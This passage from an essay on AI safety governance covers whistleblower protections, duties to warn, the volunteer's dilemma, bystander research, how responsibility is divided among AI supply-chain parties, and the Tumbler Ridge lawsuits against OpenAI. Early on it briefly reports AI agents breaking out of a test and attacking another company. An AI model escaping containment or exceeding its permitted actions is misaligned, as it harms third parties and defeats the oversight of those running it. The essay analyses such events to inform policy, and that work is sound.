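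The danger also has to be very large. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk in nearly the same way as the Frontier Act, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe these conditions are met, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

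SB 53 might not protect an OpenAI employee who had warned a government body that agents could break out of a test and attack another company, as they did in the Hugging Face breach. The law would protect that employee only if safety was part of the job and there was reason to expect catastrophic harm, and an attack on a website that hosts models might not qualify. Sayidali and colleagues, who use the same example to argue for a federal law, think it unclear whether existing rules would protect such a person. They note that most state laws cover only reports of legal violations, though New York's is an exception.

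SB 53 is better at ensuring that someone reads a warning. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly on its investigation, and give its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Frontier developers may not use contracts or policies to prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the requirement to post notices of employees' rights. These rules would not have covered the analyst in the grid attack, because the security firm was a deployer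 and not a frontier developer.

#### The European Union

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is an online inbox for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models and some other AI systems. They can report in any EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they should receive feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. When it launched the tool, the Commission warned that the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation would not automatically cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026.

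Three months would be too long for someone who has ten days to prevent an attack. But the Directive also protects people who go public if they have reported a breach and the authorities have not taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the breach may pose an imminent danger to the public. This is close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted.

The Directive's weakness is that it covers only reports of breaches. This is a bigger problem at the security firm, which probably did not break the Act by ignoring the analyst's note, than at a developer of the most powerful models, where failing to assess and reduce systemic risks is itself a breach.

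#### The federal bill

The broadest protection would come from the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would cover the analyst because it applies to any kind of business and to dangers from using AI as well as developing it. An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the employee, pay double the lost wages and compensate for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

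The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that already applies to federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, the chief of the US Park Police told a newspaper that she had too few officers and that a busy road had become less safe. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, and found that she had disclosed such a danger. An employee of an AI company could therefore report, with protection, a hazard much less serious than a catastrophe. A general prediction that AI will one day escape human control would probably not be protected, because it is not specific enough.

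The bill also does not protect disclosures to journalists or on social media. Its ban on discrimination in the "terms and conditions" of employment or post-employment might well have protected Kokotajlo's equity if he had taken his concerns to Congress, but he wanted to be free to warn the public.

Employees would also have to show that their dismissal was connected to their report. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The Senate bill would use the rules of proof from an aviation law, under which an employee has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would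 have dismissed the person anyway, which is fair because the employer has most of the records.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

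Saxena reported that, according to Trahan's office, the original Frontier Act would have put California's frontier safety law, SB 53, under federal control. Employees in California could lose protection if Congress displaced SB 53's whistleblower rules without passing others at least as strong.

#### A right to speak or a duty

All three measures protect employees who speak, but none obliges them to. Every American state requires certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected child abuse. A similar rule for AI companies would help employees who want to speak but feel it would be disloyal, because they could say that the law required it.

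A legal duty to speak could also punish junior staff for misreading ambiguous test results, and give everyone else a reason not to look at them. Regulators might receive so many defensive reports that they missed the important ones. A legal duty is easier to defend for senior safety staff, whose job is to judge these risks and who have the authority to find out more. For other employees, the duty is better left as a moral one, and it is fair to expect more of them as their legal protection improves.

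### Public warnings in 2026

In 2024, AI company employees had to ask their companies for permission to criticise them. By July 2026, when employees published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", some of the companies were giving similar warnings themselves. Axios reports that, in the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to create a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability.

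In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", as WLRN reports. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who still leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. In response, Senator Bernie Sanders called on senators to meet to discuss the danger.

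These were opinions about where the whole technology is going, so Coxon and Hubinger could give them without revealing company secrets. That makes them easier to publish than a report of a particular fault, but harder to act on. If a researcher expects disaster within ten years, a regulator has a reason to investigate but still has to find out what to change. A report that one model can disable a water plant would show the regulator which safeguard to demand. Both kinds of warning are useful, but whistleblower laws mainly protect reports of specific faults.

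### Scientists who warn and go on building

Physicists who worked on the atomic bomb faced the same choice between leaving and staying. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, led by James Franck, sent the US government a secret report. They wrote that events had made them a small group of citizens aware of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb to international observers in a desert or on a barren island. They also predicted a nuclear arms race unless countries agreed on controls. A panel of four leading scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

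The Franck group warned the right people, gave reasons and suggested an alternative, while continuing to work for the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project but did not warn anyone about the bomb at the time. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he left Los Alamos in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up. He agreed to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons, and only later campaigned publicly against nuclear weapons. In 1995, he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Pugwash Conferences, the scientists' organisation he had helped to found.

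Neither the report nor the resignation stopped the bomb, so the outcome doesn't show which choice was better. It is more helpful to ask why someone has a duty. A warning can satisfy a duty that comes from knowing about a risk, because it gives the knowledge to people who can act. Someone who created the risk should also try to reduce it, just as a driver whose brakes are failing should try to stop the car as well as shout to the pedestrians.

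Some scientists can reply that their work reduces the danger. Hubinger's research is meant to make AI systems safer, and Anthropic would lose some of that work if he left. His own estimate of a 10 percent chance that AI kills eight billion people implies an expected loss of 800 million lives. A safety researcher who lowered that chance by one thousandth of a percentage point would save 80,000 lives on average, and a colleague who raised it by the same amount, perhaps by making training faster, would cause as many deaths. The defence therefore depends on the work a person does, and it can fail even for safety researchers if their work mainly helps the company to release more dangerous models sooner.

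Scientists who make models more capable usually have to defend their work by arguing that someone else would do it if they didn't, which excuses them no more than it excuses their employers. And if one person's departure would make no difference, it is hard to see why that person needs to stay to influence the company.

Rotblat's example is most useful to AI researchers as a way of deciding when to stop. He had a specific reason for building the bomb, and he stopped when that reason no longer applied. He later recalled that some colleagues shared his worries but wanted to see first whether the bomb would work. A researcher who believes that AI might kill everyone, yet helps to build it, should be able to say what evidence would make them stop. Stating this publicly would make it harder to change later, and outsiders would learn more from it than from another estimate of the probability of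 doom.

### Citizens and Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that everyone whose actions help to sustain a harmful process shares responsibility for changing it, even if they have done nothing wrong. Her main example was clothing made in sweatshops. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt did not lock the factory's fire exit and may not know which factory made the shirt, but millions of purchases, contracts and investments together keep workers in danger.

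She contrasted this with a liability model, which identifies wrongdoers and usually excuses everyone else. Under her social connection model, responsibility is forward-looking and carries no blame for the past. It is also political, because people fulfil it by working with others to change institutions. Refusing to buy one shirt does little, but joining a campaign that forces retailers to inspect factories may do a lot. Courts can still punish the factory owner, since the two models apply to different questions.

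Young was writing about structural injustice, in which ordinary social processes leave some groups under threat while others gain. AI partly fits this description. Customers pay for the models, pension funds invest in the companies and voters elect the officials who regulate them, usually without breaking any rule. The gains go mainly to owners and customers, while people who never agreed to the risk also bear it. The description fits less well when a disaster could kill rich and poor alike. It also fits less well for someone who has never used AI and owns no shares, and who is connected to the process mainly as a voter or possible victim.

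Young gave four measures for working out how much each person should do:

- **Power.** People who can influence the process should do more, and should concentrate on the parts they can change. A hospital manager who buys AI services can ask a developer for evidence of safety that a patient would never get.
- **Privilege.** People who benefit from the process can usually afford to change their behaviour. A well-paid investor in AI companies could give up some profit more easily than a warehouse worker could give up a job that requires an AI system.
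- **Interest.** People who stand to lose most have a special reason to act, and often understand the problem best. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home knows what a four-day blackout would mean.
- **Collective ability.** People who already belong to a union, a church or a professional association can organise more easily than people who would have to start from nothing.

Such a duty would require little of most citizens. In a column in The Progressive, a student urges readers to call their representatives and ask what their plan is for an AI catastrophe. These calls can make a difference if many people make them. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in the November 2026 elections said in an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the finding combines AI with data centres, some of those voters may have been worried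 about electricity bills rather than catastrophes.

Other surveys suggest that people mainly expect governments to control the danger. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. In a survey of 3,513 people in the UK published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88 percent thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. Neither question covered blame or compensation after a disaster, so respondents could still hold the developer liable. Both surveys predate the Hugging Face breach. But they fit Young's model fairly well, because they suggest that citizens could best meet their responsibility by pressing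 governments to act.

One objection to Young is that her third measure, interest, burdens the people whom the danger already threatens. The person on the ventilator has the greatest interest in a secure grid, but may have little money, influence or energy for politics. It seems unfair to give her a duty because other people put her at risk. Young could reply that interest is only one of four measures, and that the other three all place the duty on someone else. Interest is also a reason to include victims in decisions, since campaigners who ignore them often misunderstand what they need. This answers only part of the objection, because Young gave no weights for the measures. Someone with a large interest and almost no power cannot tell from her theory whether she owes a great deal or nearly nothing. A sensible rule would base how much a person has to give up on her power and privilege, and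 use interest to decide whom the others should consult.

Martha Nussbaum raised a different problem in her foreword to Young's book. If people have a responsibility to act and do nothing for years, it is strange to say that nobody may blame them. Young thought that citizens could criticise one another for doing too little, but that blame made people defensive and divided them when they needed to cooperate. That may be a good reason for a campaign to avoid blame, but it doesn't show that blame is undeserved. A hospital manager who for years ignored every warning about an AI supplier, when asking questions would have been easy, would deserve some blame, but the ventilator user who never wrote to her senator would not.

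## The case for dividing the duty, and the risk that nobody then acts

Each party considered so far can do something about a dangerous AI system that the others can't. In the invented attack on a power grid, for example, only the developer could have changed the model for every customer, and only the grid operator could repair the flaw. A law that placed the whole duty on one party would require that party to do things it can't and excuse the others from things they could easily do.

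Many AI products depend on even more organisations. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes AI supply chains as networks of outsourced models, data and tools. A hospital might use a model that one company trained, a second retrained on data from a third, and a fourth hosts. Nobody in this chain knows everything the others know.

The case for dividing the duty is that each party should be responsible for what only it can do, and should act as a backup where several could do the same thing. Cloud computing companies already divide security this way, with the provider protecting the data centre and the customer deciding who may log in. *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, a proposal on the software site GitHub, divides the work among model providers, the service providers that deploy the models, and customers. For example, service providers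 would run the software and test it by attacking it, while customers would decide which uses are acceptable and supervise their own users.

Having backups, which engineers call defence in depth, also protects against mistakes. Suppose three parties check for the same danger and each misses it one time in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if each relaxes because two others are checking, and misses the danger half the time, all three will miss it one time in eight, which is more often than one careful party working alone.

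### What 272 experts thought

The largest survey on this question supports dividing the duty, but not equally. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

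The panel rated seven kinds of actor: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance bodies, users, and people affected by AI. Each received a score for responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- obligation, or how far the actor should lead efforts to address the risk
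- capability, or how far it has the skills and resources to do so
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm

The panel gave general-purpose developers a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks. Governance bodies, including governments, regulators and technical standards organisations, received 4 or 5 on most. Affected people received only 2 or 3 on most risks, although the panel rated them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that they lack the power to reduce the risks, so holding them responsible could add to the harm.

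The results for infrastructure providers, which supply computing power and data, are harder to interpret. Their median score of 2 on most risks measures vulnerability. Saeri and colleagues call their responsibility "comparatively low" in one passage, but moderate to high across many risks in another. Panellists also disagreed. On discrimination by AI systems, one saw no way to hold infrastructure providers responsible without giving up privacy. Another thought them highly responsible, because many developers just switch on the bias-detection tool that comes with a cloud platform and trust it to work.

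Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers and governance bodies should keep the main responsibility, while everyone else adds further protection. They warn that sharing responsibility more widely could create an "accountability sink", in which many actors are responsible on paper but none in practice. They also warn that developers and governance bodies could fail together, because competition penalises careful developers and so gives them a reason to lobby the government for weaker rules.

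The study is good evidence of what AI risk specialists believe, but it can't show that they are right. People could nominate themselves, and those who chose to take part may worry more about AI than their colleagues. Among those who gave their region, 79 percent came from Europe or North America. Only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company, compared with 102 at universities, so the companies that received the highest scores had little influence on those scores. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design. Banks deploy AI and would gain if developers carried most of the responsibility, though the researchers state that the bank did not influence the analysis.

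The survey asked for a single responsibility score, which is a more serious limitation for anyone drafting a law. A government might get a 5 because it ought to lead, although it did little to cause the risk, while a developer might get a 5 because it built the model. These identical scores support different duties. The panel also rated responsibility for whole categories of risk, such as weapons and cyberattacks, rather than for particular tasks, such as warning a power company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not settle them.

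### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985) used a mathematical game to model the risk that nobody will act. In the game, one volunteer can provide something that benefits the whole group. Each member would prefer someone else to volunteer, but they all lose if nobody does.

Suppose n companies learn that criminals can use an AI model to break into software they all rely on. Any one of them could prevent the attack by spending c, and preventing it is worth b to each company, where b is larger than c. A company that acts gains b − c. A company that stays passive gains b if at least one other company acts and nothing otherwise. If each company stays passive with probability q, the chance that all the others stay passive is q^(n−1), so a passive company's expected gain is b(1 − q^(n−1)).

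If acting were clearly better, every company would act, and each would then have a reason to leave it to the others. If staying passive were clearly better, nobody would act, and each would have a reason to step in. The companies are in equilibrium only when the two choices are equally good:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

This simplifies to q^(n−1) = c/b, so each company stays passive with probability

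q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that all n companies stay passive is q^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If preventing the attack costs $1 million and is worth $10 million to each company, c/b is 0.1. The results are as follows, with a single company included for comparison:

| Number of companies | Chance that a given company acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
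| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 50 | 4.6% | 9.5% |

Adding companies adds potential volunteers, but it makes each one so much less willing to act that the group is more likely to fail. The chance that nobody acts never rises above c/b, which is 10 percent here, but this limit is higher when precautions are more expensive. If acting cost $5 million instead of $1 million, nobody would act 25 percent of the time with two companies and 42 percent of the time with five. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a bigger danger for an expensive step, such as withdrawing a model, than for a phone call.

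The value b also includes only what each company itself would lose. A blackout might cost the public $10 billion but the developer only $10 million in lost sales. If withdrawing the model cost the developer $20 million, the developer would leave it in use even if no other company could withdraw it. Dividing the duty does not cause this problem, and liability might solve it by making the developer pay for more of the public's loss.

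The formula holds only if all the companies face the same cost and benefit, learn of the danger at the same time, choose without talking to one another, care only about their own gain and act with the same probability. One company's action must also be enough. In reality, a developer can usually block a dangerous request more cheaply than a thousand deployers can, and companies can talk to each other. Some dangers also require several parties to act, because a developer can block its own model but can't repair a substation.

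Larger groups don't always do worse in practice either. *Let George Do It*, an economics paper that sets out Diekmann's model, notes that large groups that have overcome this kind of free-riding are easy to find. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke point to empirical studies in which larger groups did better. The model is more useful for explaining how sensible companies could all fail to act than for predicting how often that will happen.

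### What bystanders do in emergencies

Psychologists had tested the same fear long before Diekmann's paper. In 1964, a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 people had watched without helping. Later researchers questioned that account, but it led John Darley and Bibb Latané to study why witnesses might do nothing. In their 1968 experiment, students in separate rooms talked over an intercom, and one of them appeared to have a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were.

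Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. It made individuals much less likely to help, but the victim mainly needs at least one person to help. If bystanders decide independently, the chance of that is 86 percent with two bystanders who each help 62 percent of the time, and 84 percent with five who each help 31 percent of the time. The victim would have been about as safe with one, two or five bystanders, because the extra people only offset the drop in each person's willingness to help.

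Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined the results of many later studies and confirmed that people are less likely to help when others are present, though the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 percent of people sitting alone went to help her, but only 6 percent of those sitting with someone else did. When he was large and strong, the figures were 44 percent and 40 percent. Perhaps the obvious danger left people in no doubt that she needed help.

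Evidence from real public conflicts is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster in England. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, although most bystanders did nothing. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10 percent, which is the opposite of what the volunteer's dilemma predicts.

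The researchers counted calming gestures and touches as intervention, which gives a higher rate than a stricter definition would. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10 public conflicts* lists two more of their cautions. Many of the conflicts took place near bars and nightclubs, where alcohol may have made bystanders bolder, and the study was correlational, so it can't show that larger crowds caused more people to help.

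A street fight is also easier to respond to than a worrying test result, because bystanders can see the victim and whether anyone else has stepped in. A company that finds a dangerous capability may not know whether a criminal will ever use it, or whether another company has already told the authorities. It also has managers, lawyers and customers who may object to acting. Such a danger may be very large and still be as ambiguous as the one posed by the small, thin man. But a company, unlike a crowd of strangers, can decide in advance who will respond. These studies don't show that AI companies would leave dangers to one another, but they do suggest that confusion about whether to act is a large part of the problem, and clear rules can reduce it.

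### A named first holder, a successor and a deadline

The volunteer's dilemma also has solutions in which one particular company always acts and the others never do. No company would then gain by changing its own behaviour, and someone always prevents the harm. But identical companies cannot know which of them should volunteer. A law or an agreement made in advance can settle this by naming a first holder, the party that must perform a given task before anyone else.

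The duty should usually fall first on the party that can act soonest and most reliably, even if someone else is more to blame. A grid operator that bought faulty equipment in good faith may still be the only party that can disconnect it. Blame and compensation can wait until the danger has passed. Blame is hard to trace when many parties contributed to a harm, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands, and tracing it takes too long in an emergency. Splitting compensation among companies would not by itself make any of them act in time.

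The first holder of a task can fail, so each task also needs a successor to take over. But if the first holder is sure that its successor will step in, it gains b by waiting and only b − c by acting. It therefore needs to expect a penalty larger than c for missing its turn, even if the successor then prevents all the harm. In the example with five companies, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million, or $2 million if the failure had only a 50 percent chance of being discovered.

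The successor needs a deadline so that it knows when to stop waiting. The deadline should depend on how quickly the harm could happen and leave the successor enough time to act. To know that a deadline has passed without action, the successor must hear of the danger at the start and get confirmation when someone has dealt with it.

The *Tindall* case shows what can go wrong when one party hands responsibility for a danger to another, since the motorist and the police both allegedly left the scene with ice still on the road. A better rule would keep the first party responsible until the next confirms that it is taking over. The proposed Frontier Act has a related gap, because the commerce secretary would not have to act on a warning from the private organisations that check developers.

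An order of succession should fix who must act and when, but it shouldn't stop anyone from acting sooner. If a deployer sees an attack starting, it should close the account at once, even if the developer's deadline hasn't passed.

### An example: a model that can disable substations

Suppose a developer's testers discover that a model already on sale can take control of a device that many electricity substations use. The developer runs the model on its own servers, and the testers have confirmed the result. An outside evaluator working with them has seen it too. A plan for this kind of finding might look like this, although the deadlines are only illustrative:

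| Task | First holder | Deadline | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the dangerous requests | Developer | 24 hours after confirmation | Government body with power to suspend the model |
| Tell the cybersecurity agency, the device's manufacturer and deployers | Developer | 24 hours after confirmation | Outside evaluator |
| Check whether customers have already tried the attack | Deployers | 48 hours after the developer tells them | Developer, using its own records |
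| Warn grid operators | Cybersecurity agency | 24 hours after it hears | Manufacturer, using its customer list |
| Repair or disconnect the devices | Grid operators | 7 days after the warning | Energy regulator, which can order disconnection |

The developer has the most urgent tasks because it knows of the danger first and can block the requests for every customer. It doesn't have to warn each grid operator because it may not know which ones own the device. Operators are also more likely to trust a warning from an official agency. Deployers check for earlier attacks because they know their customers and can tell an authorised security test from a suspicious one. People who live near the substations have no task in the table, which fits their low responsibility score in the Delphi study.

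If everyone met the deadlines, the operators would have dealt with the devices nine days after the developer confirmed the result. If the agency failed to warn the operators and the manufacturer took another day to warn them, the work would take ten days. In the invented grid attack, ten days passed between the analyst's note and the blackout, so one missed deadline could use up all the time available. Operators of the most important substations should therefore get a shorter deadline, or disconnect the device from outside networks while they wait for a repair.

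The plan would change if the developer had published the model's weights, because neither the developer nor a government body could then block the requests. The grid operators would be the main defence and would need the warning within hours. The developer might have to help pay for the repairs, since publishing the weights had made it impossible to block the requests, which would have been quicker.

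The greatest weakness of any such plan is that the first holder may hide the finding. If a developer tells nobody, it misses its deadline, but no successor will know. The table therefore gives the outside evaluator a task, and employees need protection if they report that the developer has kept quiet. Naming successors achieves very little unless an evaluator or employee outside the company's control knows about the result.

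No one can write a table for every danger in advance, either. When no plan covers a danger, the organisation that discovers it could remain responsible for passing on the warning until a party better able to act confirms that it will. Under this rule, the security firm in the invented grid attack would have had to keep calling the grid operator or the cybersecurity agency until someone agreed to deal with the problem, rather than just filing the analyst's note.

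## When a company that learns of a threat must warn

Under the common-law rule for bystanders, the security firm in the invented grid attack had no legal duty to warn anyone merely because it knew a customer was probing someone else's network. The best-known exception is the special relationship between a therapist and a patient. In 2026, families from a small Canadian town sued OpenAI in federal court in California for failing to warn. The company had banned a ChatGPT user over violent content about eight months before she killed eight people, and had not told the police.

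### Tarasoff and the therapist's duty

The therapist's duty comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist in August 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help have him committed. Officers detained Poddar, decided he was rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The head of the psychiatry department then told staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her that October.

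Tarasoff's parents sued. The court explained that a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the potential victim can create a duty. The therapists had such a relationship with Poddar, so they could owe Tarasoff a duty even though she was not their patient. When a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this may mean warning the victim, telling people likely to pass the warning on, or calling the police.

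The judges allowed the parents to amend their claim and try to prove that the therapists had been careless, but did not rule on whether they had been. The claim against the police failed because the officers, although they had detained Poddar, had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists' predictions of violence were more often wrong than right. The court replied that it would judge therapists by the ordinary skill of their profession, not by hindsight, and that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. The therapists also argued that patients would stop speaking openly if their words might reach the police. The court agreed that confidentiality was important but gave more weight to the victim's life.

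Most states have followed California, at least in part. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that allow them to, and four that do neither. In California, a therapist now fulfils the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

### Threats to people nobody can name

Someone who plans to poison a reservoir may have no particular victim in mind. For mass harm, the Supreme Court of California's *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) therefore matters more than *Tarasoff*, because the threat in *Thompson* named no particular child. The county had released a juvenile offender, James, to his mother's home on temporary leave. According to the complaint, it knew that he was dangerous to young children and that he had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood if released. It warned nobody. Within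 24 hours of his release, he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away.

The majority held that the county had no duty to warn the police, local parents or James's mother, because he had not threatened any particular child. It reasoned that if agencies warned about every released offender who had once made a general threat, there would be so many warnings that people would ignore them. The police would have had no duty to act on a warning, and the mother would probably not have told her neighbours. The court said that a releasing agency might be liable for failing to warn a named or readily identifiable victim, or a group of such victims whom it could effectively warn.

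Justice Tobriner, who had written the *Tarasoff* opinion, dissented. He argued that being unable to identify the victim changes which precautions are reasonable but does not remove the duty to take them. A doctor must tell a patient that a medicine makes driving dangerous, even though nobody knows whom the patient might hit. Similarly, the county could have warned the mother, who might have watched her son more closely.

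Tobriner seems to be right, at least about mass harm. Under a strict reading of the majority's rule, a therapist would have to act on a threat against one named person but perhaps not on a threat against a whole city. The majority's practical objections are mostly reasons to choose carefully whom to warn. For example, police officers who hear of a plan to poison a reservoir can guard it without warning residents individually.

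The rule also applies to private companies. In *Anthia Vu and Hung T. Vu v. The Singer Company*, a federal appeals court followed *Thompson*. One judge wrote that she had no choice but to follow it, and called its view of foreseeability "myopic".

Some courts outside California have protected victims whom nobody could have named beforehand. In *Lipari v. Sears, Roebuck* (1980), a man who had recently left psychiatric treatment at a Veterans Administration hospital fired a shotgun into an Omaha nightclub, killing one person and wounding another. A federal court in Nebraska held that the hospital could have owed the victims a duty if it should have foreseen a danger to a class of people that included them. Nebraska's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

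Washington's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016). A psychiatrist's long-term patient had spoken of killing people but had never named his former girlfriend or her children as targets. The patient killed her and one of her sons. The court held that the psychiatrist owed a duty to all foreseeable victims, and left it to a jury to decide whether these victims were foreseeable. But a former girlfriend is a much more obvious target than a stranger in a nightclub, so *Volk* is weaker support than *Lipari* for a duty to the victims of a random attack.

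The Supreme Court of Canada has accepted that a threatened group can be specific enough to justify disclosure. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man accused of assaulting a sex worker told a psychiatrist hired by his own lawyer that he planned to kill other sex workers in one area of Vancouver. The court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose this despite legal privilege, because there was a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable group. It also said that a threat could be urgent even if the violence was some time away. However, the court did not impose a duty to disclose.

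### Tumbler Ridge

The Canadian families' lawsuits against OpenAI depend on what the company knew, and much of that is still in dispute. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that its automated system detected the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and that human reviewers considered whether to refer her to the police. The company said the reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning", so it closed the account in June 2025 without a referral. She got around the ban by opening a second account.

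On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed two members of her family at home. She then went to the local secondary school, shot dead five students and an educational assistant, and killed herself.

The plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account found a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected this recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. No court has yet decided whether either claim is true. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter regretting that the company had not alerted the authorities, but his regret does not establish that OpenAI had a legal duty to do so.

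In September, people who had witnessed the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed them on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province announced its own suit on 21 September, and its attorney general complained that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

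OpenAI first asked the court to send the cases to Canada. It argued that the cases involve British Columbia's police, schools, mental-health treatment and gun laws, and that the witnesses are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province answered that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley scheduled a hearing on the motion for 17 December.

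On 18 November, OpenAI also asked her to dismiss all 41 suits. It argued that it had no duty to alert the police, that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. It added that the user had been sending only about three messages a day since November 2025 and had not mentioned the school in any of more than 10,000 messages.

In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Corley refused to keep most of the conversations sealed, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed OpenAI to conceal one person's name and instructions for making weapons. The ruling should let outsiders compare OpenAI's account with the messages, but it does not settle whether the company had to warn anyone.

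#### OpenAI's new rule and Canada's response

Before the shooting, OpenAI's threshold for calling the police was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (quoted in Geist, 2026, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*). In its letter to Solomon, the company said it had made this test more flexible. A case can now qualify even if the user has not revealed a target, a method and a time, and OpenAI said it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account under the new rule. Global News asked when the change took effect but got no answer.

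As written, this voluntary rule goes further than *Thompson* requires of a public agency, because it does not depend on an identifiable victim. But in *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI promises to notify the police only when a risk is "imminent and credible", and it can change its policy at any time. In December, 21 American prosecutors asked AI companies to refer serious threats to the police or mental-health crisis teams. According to WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, they complained that OpenAI had no policy requiring such referrals.

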